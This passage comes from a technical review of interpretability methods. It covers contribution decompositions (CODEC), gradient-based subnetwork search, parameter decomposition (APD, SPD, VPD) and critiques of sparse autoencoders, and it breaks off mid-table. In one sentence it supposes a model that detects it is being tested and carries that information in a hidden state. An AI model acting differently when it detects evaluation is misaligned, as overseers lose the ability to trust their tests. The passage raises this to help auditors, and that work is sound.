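All of these methods still describe activations. Melander and colleagues decompose contributions instead, in a method they call CODEC. Their main test used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Each of its layers consists of channels, and a channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image. CODEC works as follows:

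- Choose one number to explain. For each image, Melander and colleagues used the score of the class that the network ranked highest.
- Compute the contribution of every hidden unit to that number with Integrated Gradients.
- Add up the contributions over all positions in a channel, which leaves one number per channel and image.
- Repeat this for the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.
- Train an SAE on the positive contributions, with three times as many dictionary entries as channels.

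Each dictionary entry, called a mode, is a group of channels that tend to raise the winning score together. Melander and colleagues also trained the same kind of SAE on activations for comparison. The two SAEs explained 85% and 84% of the variance in their data.

Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, and they became sparser with depth. Part of the extra sparsity is almost automatic, because a unit's contribution is small if either its activation or its gradient is small. Contributions could also be positive or negative, while ResNet-50's activations are never negative after ReLU. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the winning score at some positions tended to lower it strongly at others. This relationship weakened in later layers.

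Contribution modes matched image classes better than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network, although the SAE never received class labels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gradients contain information about the network's predictions. Each image's contributions depend on the gradient of its predicted class, and ResNet-50 usually predicts the right one. Two images with similar activations can therefore have very different contributions if the network classifies them differently.

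The ablation results don't have this problem, because they measure what happens to the network. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode that matched it best and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognize black widows and little else. Across classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes, and removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate a class. These results support using contributions to control the network, but they don't show how much the SAE adds, since one could also rank the channels by their average contribution to a class without training anything.

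The clearest evidence that matching a class is different from causing its prediction came from a vision transformer, ViT-B. Its activation modes matched the classes better than its contribution modes did, but removing the channels in contribution modes affected the intended class more selectively. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in a class's best activation mode from the residual stream hurt other classes more than the intended one. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these channels both represent a class and suppress it.

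They have only measured how long it takes to compute a language model's contributions, and have not decomposed them. On Gemma-3n, which has 5.4 billion parameters, Integrated Gradients took about 8 seconds for a 128-token input, and a version of activation times gradient took 0.7 seconds. At 8 seconds each, a million such inputs would take about three months on the same hardware.

### Decomposing gradients with respect to the weights

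We can also take the gradient with respect to the weights to see which weights matter on a particular input. In the two-neuron network from the background, neuron 2 is off on the state (1, 0.5), so the gradient of y is zero for all its weights. For neuron 1, the gradient is 2 for the weight that reads the first coordinate and 1 for the weight that writes to the second. If different inputs use different parts of a network, their gradients should be sums of a few recurring directions in the space of all weights.

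Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for those directions, which they call subnetworks. They need a number to differentiate, so they pair each input x with the model's output y_ref on another, randomly chosen input. With W for all the weights and D for a measure of the difference between two outputs, they compute

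g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y_ref)

This vector has one entry per weight and shows how to move the model's answer on x away from the reference. Two learned matrices then compress it and rebuild it:

- s = V_in g, one number per subnetwork
- ĝ = V_out s̃, where s̃ keeps only the largest entries of s by absolute value

Training minimizes the distance between g and ĝ relative to the length of g. Each column of V_out is a subnetwork with the same shape as the model's weights. Chrisman and colleagues restrict the subnetworks to low rank to save memory and favour simple mechanisms.

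They tested the method on small networks in which they knew what the subnetworks should be.

| Task of the network | Expected subnetworks | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store 5 features in 2 dimensions and recover them | One per feature | 19% | Found all 5 |
| Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs through 5 hidden units | One per input, with shared weights | 6.4% | Found all 10; recovered the sums' coefficients with r² = 0.92 |
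| Compute weighted sums of 30 inputs that switch on and off in groups of 5 | One per group | – | Found each group; left the spare subnetworks unused |
| Square each of 5 inputs | One per input | 32% | Found all 5 |

The second network is the most informative because every output weight helps process several inputs, and the method still separated them. In the first network, each weight belongs to a single feature, so a method could succeed by sorting weights into groups.

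Chrisman and colleagues always kept the top 10% of subnetwork values in a batch, which probably caused much of the 32% error. With only five subnetworks, this setting allows an average of half a subnetwork per input. The number of subnetworks also matters, since the method represented only three of the five squared inputs when it had three subnetworks.

They also moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time. Even in the squaring network, this mostly changed the output that the subnetwork was supposed to control. Large enough moves also changed the other outputs, but much less.

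The evidence from real models is preliminary. In an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, decomposing one attention block into 100 subnetworks left an error of 40%. Many of the subnetworks still had a recognizable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". Finding such examples among the inputs a subnetwork affects most is a fairly weak test, because it doesn't show that the subnetwork is a complete mechanism or how the mechanism works.

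Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, distinguish the work of Chrisman and colleagues from weight decomposition because it reconstructs gradients, not the weights themselves. The resulting subnetworks therefore don't have to sum to the model's weights. A subnetwork shows a direction in which changing the weights would change some outputs, but not which part of the existing weights produces those outputs now.

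### How far local effects can be trusted

Gradients describe the effects of small changes, but removing a feature or steering a model can be a large change. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on gradients also predicting the effects of larger changes well. They suspect that this works in current models because the models have more parameters than they need. Olmo and colleagues, by contrast, raise the possibility that small changes around a model's normal activations have little effect, so that the gradient is near zero even where a larger change would have a big effect.

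Saturation also hides parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose y = min(1, h₁ + h₂) and both units have an activation of 1. The gradients are zero, and removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both lowers y from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients assigns each unit 0.5 because the gradients are 1 on the first half of the path from zero. This describes the pair better than the gradients do, but it would mislead someone who expected removing one unit to lower y by 0.5. Testing whether two parts are substitutes requires removing them together.

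In CODEC, a channel's opposing effects can cancel before the decomposition begins. If a channel adds 5 to the winning score at one position and subtracts 5 at another, its total is zero, and it looks the same as a channel that does nothing. This should matter most in the early layers of ResNet-50, where strong positive and negative effects tend to occur in the same channels. CODEC also discards channels with negative totals, so its modes show only what raised the winning score.

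### Dependence on the chosen output and data

A unit's contribution depends on which output it is measured against. Suppose a unit in a language model raises every token's score by 3. It contributes 3 to the top token's score but nothing to the gap between the top two scores. The probabilities don't change either, because they depend only on differences between scores. Melander and colleagues measured contributions to the gap between the top two scores in ResNet-50 and found them about as sparse as with the top score, but similar sparsity doesn't mean that the same channels matter.

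The random references in Chrisman and colleagues' method reduce the dependence on any single target, but they make the gradients depend on how outputs differ. If two inputs produce the same output, the difference between the outputs is already at its minimum, so the gradient is zero. A mechanism that produces something common to all outputs therefore has little effect on the gradients. Chrisman and colleagues ask whether a decomposition should include circuits that support every output, which they compare to scaffolding.

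The choice of training data imposes a stricter limit. Braun and colleagues define a feature as functionally important if it helps explain the model's behaviour *on the training distribution*. Suppose a model detects that it is being tested, but this information doesn't affect its outputs on any of the text used to train the SAE. An ordinary SAE may still learn a feature for the information, because it is part of the state that the SAE has to reconstruct. Training an SAE only to match the model's outputs doesn't reward learning that feature. Yet information that the model holds but hasn't yet used may be what an auditor needs to find.

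Activations don't reveal a rule either if no input in the data triggers it. If the data never switch on neuron 2 of the two-neuron network, its activation, its contribution and the gradients for all its weights are zero, even though the weights still implement its rule.

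## The case for decomposing weights

A network's weights implement its mechanisms whether or not an input triggers them, so decomposing the weights might isolate those mechanisms directly. SAEs and transcoders instead start from the activations that the mechanisms produce.

A second argument for decomposing weights is that any subset of the resulting components can run in the original architecture. A transcoder imitates an MLP with a much wider layer and often a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things that the original network could not. Components that add up to the real weights avoid this problem because any subset of them is just another setting of those weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also expect such components to make precise edits easier, because an edit ultimately has to change the weights. Attention and MLPs both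 consist of weight matrices, so one method can handle both.

Neurons already divide an MLP's weights into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but object that it is too long and that many of its parts are polysemantic. They would prefer one component for a fact such as the sky being blue, even if the network spreads that fact over many neurons and layers. Removing the component should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and on no others.

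### One matrix, many splits

The simplest part of a matrix is a rank-one component, written u vᵀ. Given an input x, it returns (v · x) u, so it reads along v and writes along u. The matrix that feeds the neurons in the two-neuron network is the 2×2 identity, since neuron 1 reads the first coordinate and neuron 2 reads the second. We can split it into two rank-one components along the axes or along the diagonals:

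- I = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1)
- I = a aᵀ + b bᵀ, with a = (1, 1)/√2 and b = (1, −1)/√2

Both sums are exact, and so is the sum for any other rotation. Nothing in the matrix favours one of them.

The inputs can determine which split needs fewer components. On (1, 0), the first axis component returns (1, 0) and the second returns (0, 0), so one component is enough. The diagonal components return (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and only their sum is correct. The same is true of (0, 1), so if these are the only inputs, the axis split needs one component for each and the diagonal split needs two. If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the diagonal split would need one and the axis split two. If the inputs pointed in every direction, no rotation would have an advantage.

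Which components we can delete also depends on the rest of the network. On the state (1, 0.5), the identity matrix alone needs both axis components to return the right vector. But neuron 2 has a bias of −1 and stays off whether its input is 0.5 or 0, so we can delete the second component without changing the MLP's output. With the diagonal split, deleting b bᵀ lowers y from 2.5 to 2, and deleting a aᵀ lowers it to 1.

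Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, doesn't depend on the inputs or the rest of the network. It picks perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the matrix stretches vectors along them. The identity matrix stretches every direction equally, so SVD doesn't single out one way to split it. SVD also never returns more parts than the rank of the matrix. When a network stores five features in two dimensions, SVD splits the matrix that stores them into two parts, and most inputs need both. The same matrix can be split into five rank-one parts, one per feature, so that an input with one feature needs only one part.

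### Choosing components by their effects

Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. They wanted individually simple components that sum to the original weights, with as few as possible needed to process any one input.

Each APD component is a full set of weights for the network. In every training step, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, then runs the network with the sum of the k highest-scoring components as its weights. Training pushes the resulting output towards the original output, the sum of all the components towards the original weights, and the matrices inside the active components towards low rank.

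APD recovered the expected mechanisms in three toy networks, up to small errors. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three obstacles to using it on larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million parameters would require storing 670 billion numbers. APD also works only in a narrow range of settings, including k, and nobody knows the right value of k in advance for a real model. Finally, estimates based on gradients can be wrong about the effect of removing a part.

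Their method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each matrix separately into rank-one components. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each component takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. SPD replaces k and the gradient scores with a learned causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for each component on each input. Removing all or part of a component doesn't change the output if g is 0, but the component has to stay if g is 1. In training, SPD multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, checks whether the output stays the same, and penalizes high values of g.

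On a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD used five of its 20 available components, one per feature, and the others shrank to almost nothing. The components' lengths were within 1% of those in the real weights, while APD's had been about 10% too short. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted a 2×2 identity matrix in the middle of the network. SPD split it into two components, and almost every input needed both. The five features point in five directions, so no rotation of the two components would have let most inputs use only one, and only the sum of the two is meaningful.

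It can be hard to tell whether a decomposition is correct. In another toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD and SPD both split the input matrix into 100 components, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into 100 components, whereas SPD split it into 50 that act as a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think that SPD's result is right and that APD's came from a poor choice of k. But SPD also produced about 100 components when its penalty on importance was too strong, although the reconstruction error was then high enough to indicate a problem. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this splitting largely disappears if the masks can't fall below zero.

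Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers. They trained a two-layer model to find an earlier occurrence of a marker token and repeat the token that followed it. The decomposition used one component in each query and key matrix, one in the first layer's value matrix, and 11 in the second layer's value matrix, which must carry which of 128 tokens to repeat. They also decomposed GPT-2 Small on only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD kept 96 components active. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP made the model much less likely to predict the right sport, but it could still produce Tiger Woods's name when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

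When a decomposition covers only two sentences, nearly all of the model's weights go unused, so the decomposition can turn them into new mechanisms that the original model doesn't have. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith added losses computed with only some of the matrices replaced at a time. Larger decompositions depend heavily on how one tests the components that count as unneeded.

### Why removing unneeded parts together is too weak a test

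A simple test removes every supposedly unneeded component at once and checks the output, but it can miss components that cancel each other. Suppose three components contribute +3, +5 and −5 to an output of 3. If the last two have an importance of 0, the test removes both, the output stays at 3, and the decomposition passes. But removing only the +5 gives −2, and removing only the −5 gives 8. The output therefore depends on both, and an explanation that leaves them out would mislead anyone who edits one of them.

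This kind of cancellation can make a decomposition look simpler than it is. Suppose the 2×2 identity receives inputs along both axes and both diagonals. Splitting it by axis requires one component for inputs on the axes and two for inputs on the diagonals. A false decomposition could instead have one component for each of the four directions, with only the matching one marked as important on each input. These four add up to twice the identity, so the decomposition also needs a filler component equal to minus the identity, marked as unimportant on every input. All five then sum to the true weights, and the matching component alone gives the right output for each input. But if we keep the filler and remove the other unimportant components, the input (1, 0) returns (0, 0).

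Bushnaq and colleagues take this to its extreme, with one made-up component for every training input and a filler for the rest. This decomposition passes the simple test perfectly, even though it is a lookup table of the model's outputs and shows nothing about how the model computes them.

They therefore require the output to stay about the same when one removes the unneeded components in *any* combination and by any amount. Each component gets a mask

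m = g + (1 − g) r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

so that the masked matrix is Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1. The ±5 pair now fails with an importance of 0, because the two masks rarely match. This requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains input A and another explains input B, running the network with both sets should still give the right output on each.

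SPD picks r at random, which catches the ±5 pair but can miss many small effects that add up. Suppose 100 unneeded components each contribute +0.1 and another 100 each contribute −0.1. Random masks typically give an error of around 0.4, but removing all the negative components and keeping all the positive ones gives an error of 10. Bushnaq and colleagues found such weaknesses in decompositions trained only on random masks, so they added an adversary that searches for the most damaging values of r. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

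The same example shows how an adversary can be too strict. If a network stores many circuits in superposition, the inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel. An unrestricted adversary could keep only the errors with one sign, which would make inactive circuits look important. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of r for every passage in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that affect many inputs.

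### How VPD trains its components

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the components fail to cover. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

L = 0.5 L_adv + 0.5 L_rand + 0.0002 L_imp + 0.0001 L_freq + 10⁷ L_Δ

- L_rand is the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output with random masks.
- L_adv is the same divergence with masks that the adversary has adjusted, by gradient ascent, to make it as large as possible.
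- L_imp adds up g^p over all components and averages the sum over token positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the total closer to a count of the important components.
- L_freq is (1/N) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c), where N is the number of token positions in the batch and s_c is the sum of g^p for component c over those positions.
- L_Δ is the average squared entry of Δ. The importance of Δ is always 0, so the masks can also remove it.

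The loss includes a frequency term because a rank-one component can still serve two purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues saw components that seemed to serve one purpose when the read value was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. L_imp doesn't discourage this, because the penalty for one component that matters at eight positions is the same as for two that matter at four positions each. Before dividing by N, L_freq is about 25 for the single component and about 19 for the pair, so splitting the component lowers this term.

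A separate transformer predicts the importance values. It reads the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at every token position, including later ones. Judging by its dimensions, the transformer in the main experiment has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. The random and adversarial masks limit how much computation can be hidden in this transformer, because the decomposed model's output has to stay correct even when the masks keep components that the transformer marked for removal.

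VPD still depends on the data. If no training text activates neuron 2, the components and Δ together still contain its rule, but no term in the loss rewards separating that rule from other unneeded weights.

### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large text dataset. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embedding matrices.

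| Layer | Components available | Alive | Important per token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A component counted as "alive" if its average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 2% of its living components at a typical position. Some matrices had few living components. The query matrix of the second layer, which has 768 rows and columns, had only 15.

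The researchers measured the model's cross-entropy under several kinds of mask, without Δ, to see how much of the model's ability these components preserve. They also compared each result with the model's training history.

| Masks | Cross-entropy | Share of training after which the model did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
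| Only components with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| g itself as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only components with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the 205 or so important components lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The loss is modest considering that most of the weights' components are removed at every position in every layer, but the reduced model still predicts no better than the full model did after an eighth of its training. Random masks do less damage because they leave about half of each unneeded component in place, which suggests that the "unneeded" components together still contribute to the model's performance.

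Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 dictionary mentioned in the background scored about as well on this measure with only one layer replaced. The comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

The adversary did much more damage. It raised the KL divergence to 0.83 with 20 steps of optimization, 1.35 with 40, 3.8 with 80, 25 with 160 and 40 with 320. A divergence of 25 means that the tokens the original model expects have become billions of times less likely. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded components destroys the model's predictions, and the decomposition doesn't meet the standard that motivated it.

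The failure at 160 steps is hard to dismiss as an artefact. The adversary in this test had to use the same masks across a whole batch, which was supposed to keep it from exploiting noise in individual passages. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that total robustness would be too much to ask, and that it may be enough to withstand the removals people are likely to try. That argument is reasonable for a single edit. They also expect that better training can make the decomposition much more robust.

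### Stable numbers, unstable components

Larger SAEs and transcoders often split one feature into several narrower ones. VPD should be less prone to this, because the narrower copies would interfere with each other whenever the masks left several of them on. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number ever active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number ever active in transcoders grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

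They also checked how many parts in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a large one. The share was 57% for transcoders that read and write at one layer, and 2.7% for VPD. VPD's low share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a component with no close match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's components generally matched poorly between runs.

Between VPD runs with different random starts, a component's write direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with its closest match, and its read direction had 0.52. Untrained components scored about 0.13. Transcoders trained on the model's final output scored 0.35 to 0.44, while those trained the usual way, to match each layer's output, scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. The identity matrix shows how this could happen when inputs need several components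 together. But until someone can tell these harmless differences from errors, a single VPD component is weak evidence of a distinct mechanism.

VPD's components were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In the test, a judge model had to pick out the one text in a set that did not activate a component. When importance values below 0.1 were ignored, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained on the final output.

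### A fair comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared accuracy by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD raised the cross-entropy less than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters.

But VPD had an advantage in training, because its losses measure the model's final output, while the transcoders learned to match each layer separately. The researchers therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. These transcoders can learn from clean inputs from the original model or from altered inputs, which include the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in cross-entropy for ordinary transcoders and for VPD.

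| Method | Tested as trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained together on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 on altered inputs |
| Transcoders trained together on altered inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 on clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | – | 0.32–0.42 in all three tests |

When the objectives are matched, VPD's lead disappears. The best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for, and much worse under others. A transcoder trained on altered inputs seems to learn partly to correct the errors of earlier transcoders, which the original MLP does not do. VPD's scores were consistent across conditions, and this is better evidence for weight decomposition than its lead in the first comparison.

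Even in the matched comparison, the two methods use different information to select what is active. A transcoder selects its features using the input to its own layer, while VPD's importance network selects components using activations from the whole model, including those at later tokens. None of the sparsity counts include this network.

### Attention computations across several heads

Each component of a query or key matrix reads one direction of the residual stream but can write to every head in the layer. This makes it possible to split attention by what it does instead of by head. Before the softmax, a head's attention score from position i to position j is a sum over pairs of query components c and key components k:

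score = Σ (v_c · x_i)(u_c · R u_k)(v_k · x_j)

Here x_i and x_j are the states at the two positions, u_c and u_k are the parts of the write directions that belong to this head, and R depends on the distance between the positions. The middle factor shows how strongly two components interact at each distance, and it does not depend on the text.

In the second layer, one query component was important on 97% of tokens and one key component on nearly 100%. Their interaction was strongest over short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component made no visible difference. A researcher who studied only the layer's most obvious "previous token head" would have missed part of this computation.

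The same query component also interacts with a key component that responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries. Different heads do this over different distances.

A third example shows why a component's activation isn't the same as its importance. One query component is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and on verbs such as "seem", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", because two key components respond to those words. After "she" or "they", the query component is just as active but there is no matching key, so removing it usually makes little difference. The query and key components together detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", mainly in one attention head and partly in a second. The detector is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

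### Small circuits that fail the stronger test

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the components behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The smallest set of components they found that keeps this prediction when all the others are removed together has six members. Four of these carry information about the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

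The six components are enough to produce the answer, but they are an incomplete explanation. If an adversary can keep some of the other components and remove the rest, the probability of "her" drops below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 components, and the probability under attack was 0.443. In the full model, other components have to suppress computations that would produce a different answer.

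Removing the small circuit's last attention component from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The model also predicted "his" for the princess sentence when it was run with only the six components found for "The prince lost", which suggests that it uses the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

The connections in these circuits are computed from gradients, so they have the same problems with thresholds and saturation described earlier. They show how strongly one component influences another on one prompt, but not how components combine at a neuron's nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet explained the computation itself, and have only preliminary evidence that these interactions are simple.

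### Editing a component by hand

If a component reads one thing and writes another, replacing its write direction should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. In the third layer's MLP, they found several components that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They took one of these and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o":

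W′ = W − u vᵀ + u′ vᵀ

The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Changing what the model predicts after every colon would not have worked, because most colons are not part of emoticons. The edit needed no training examples of the new behaviour, although finding the component to edit required the full decomposition.

The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to the weights. They trained LoRA on the same matrix, using examples in which the component was important. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The hand edit was the first method the researchers tried, and they had picked the task because a few components seemed to handle only that task. The result shows that the meaning of a weight component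 can guide an edit, but ordinary training worked better when there were enough labelled examples.

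## Do the features belong to the model or to its data?

An ordinary SAE learns only from a collection of activation vectors. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) surveyed methods of this kind, which rely on the hope that a large enough collection can reveal the variables in a network's computation. Critics object that a dictionary learned this way is likely to describe the activations, and indirectly the training text, but miss the variables the network uses.

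### The argument against using activations alone

Real data contain far more statistical structure than a model can use, and much of it survives in the activations because they are transformed inputs. Suppose a network receives two numbers and treats them as independent, although every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve. The activations then lie on a curve too, and a dictionary may have a feature for each segment of it, even though no part of the network uses the curve.

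The sparsest description of a network's state need not match how the network built that state, as the two-neuron network showed, or what later layers read from it. Suppose objects are red or blue and square or circular, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can lower L0 from 2 to 1 by learning a feature for each combination, such as "red square". The opposite mistake can occur when three features are active in each of two groups. Describing every pair takes nine active features and describing the groups separately takes six, so training for sparsity would favour the separate features even if later layers used the pairs.

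Finally, computing something leaves by-products in the activations. The original example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². Three neurons are enough to show the problem:

h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2)), y = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

For x = 1, 2 and 3, the activations are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and y is 1, 4 and 9. The rest of the network receives only y, so the only direction that matters is (1, 2, 2). If the data contained just these inputs, an SAE could use one feature per input, each pointing along that input's activation vector. It would reconstruct these activations perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its closest feature would have a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with (1, 2, 2).

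Here (1, 2, 2) is easy to read from the output weights. That is much harder if a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each with 10 neurons, because every neuron then takes part in about 20 of them. A dictionary for this layer could contain many directions that seem related to some task but that the next layer never uses. The critics conclude that a decomposition has to include information about how the network uses its activations. Their objection also applies to studying individual neurons without looking at the rest of the network.

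### Replies to the argument

In the x² example, the gradient of y with respect to the activations is (1, 2, 2) on every input, so a principal component analysis of gradients finds the right direction. But this supports the critics' main point, because the gradient contains information from outside the layer. The example also doesn't show that gradients can separate thousands of overlapping functions.

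Interventions can also help. If changing a feature has no effect on the output, the feature may describe only the data. However, a direction can affect the output without being the right one. Adding (3, 2, 1) to the activations in the example raises y by 9, although (3, 2, 1) is just the activation vector for x = 3.

A more fundamental reply is that people may not need the network's exact variables. Someone who has features for "red square" and "red circle" can combine their effects to find the effect of "red". The critics answer that raw neurons can also be combined, without losing any information to reconstruction error, and that a decomposition was supposed to work out how to combine them. The reply is more convincing when the goal is to learn what information a layer holds than when it is to explain a computation.

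An analysis of a network can't leave out the data entirely, even when it decomposes the weights. The same weights might be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another, and nobody can judge a classifier that separates A from B without knowing what A and B are.

The critics see transcoders and end-to-end SAEs as improvements but doubt that the current versions solve every case. If an MLP only rotates the plane that contains the unused curve, a transcoder can still learn a feature for each segment of the curve and predict the rotated points well. End-to-end SAEs should handle this case better, because features for the curve don't help to preserve the output. But they could still learn a "red square" feature, because features for the four colour-shape combinations preserve the output perfectly and are sparser than separate features for colours and shapes.

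The critics accept that these examples don't prove that activation-based methods are hopeless. The examples show how a dictionary can go wrong, but not how often this happens in trained language models.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no learned computation, so any features found in it must come from the data or the architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a new random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a token no longer had a consistent representation. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, and measured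 how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

In the larger models, features from trained and random networks got similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits what *Towards Monosemanticity* had found earlier, that such scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

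The likely explanation is that text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and each has its own embedding. If an input is x = Dz, with only a few nonzero entries in z, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of the same few features along new directions. The nonlinearities in an MLP complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a random MLP can preserve such structure and perhaps make it sparser.

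So a good explanation score can't show that a feature is part of the computation the model learned. Neither can the transcoders' lead on a similar score, described in the section on layer writes.

The experiment doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find only structure in the data, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim this. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare in the way that words are. An SAE feature for something that no single token reveals is therefore better evidence of learning than a feature for a word.

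One can also keep the trained model and randomize part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the dictionary directions or the encoder at random values, or let the directions move only if their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at or above 0.8. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72.

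The limit of 0.8 is looser than it seems, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen perpendicular direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions almost never have a similarity of 0.6. Freezing the directions completely is the stricter control.

### A language model with known parts

Synthetic data make it possible to check a dictionary against known features. In the same paper, the researchers generated vectors in 100 dimensions, each a sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and trained four types of SAE on them. When all the directions were equally common, SAEs that kept a fixed number of the largest activations for each vector recovered 99.9% of the directions. Another type recovered only three, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than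 others, as in real activations, the best type recovered 43% and the rest 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. SAEs can therefore miss even the features of the data.

These vectors did not come from a model, so they can't show whether an SAE finds a computation. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, designed a language model for that purpose. It has five layers and learned from children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations at each token:

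m = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in r_mid))

Every MLP output is a sum of eight vectors from a known list. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A judge model given a description of a neuron could distinguish text that activated the neuron from other text with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

They then trained an SAE on the outputs of the middle layer's MLP and a transcoder to predict the same outputs, each with 8,192 features. To measure alignment, they found the learned direction closest to each neuron's true write direction and averaged the cosine similarities. The table covers different numbers of active features and different ways of encouraging sparsity during training.

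| Setting | Error, SAE | Error, transcoder | Alignment, SAE | Alignment, transcoder |
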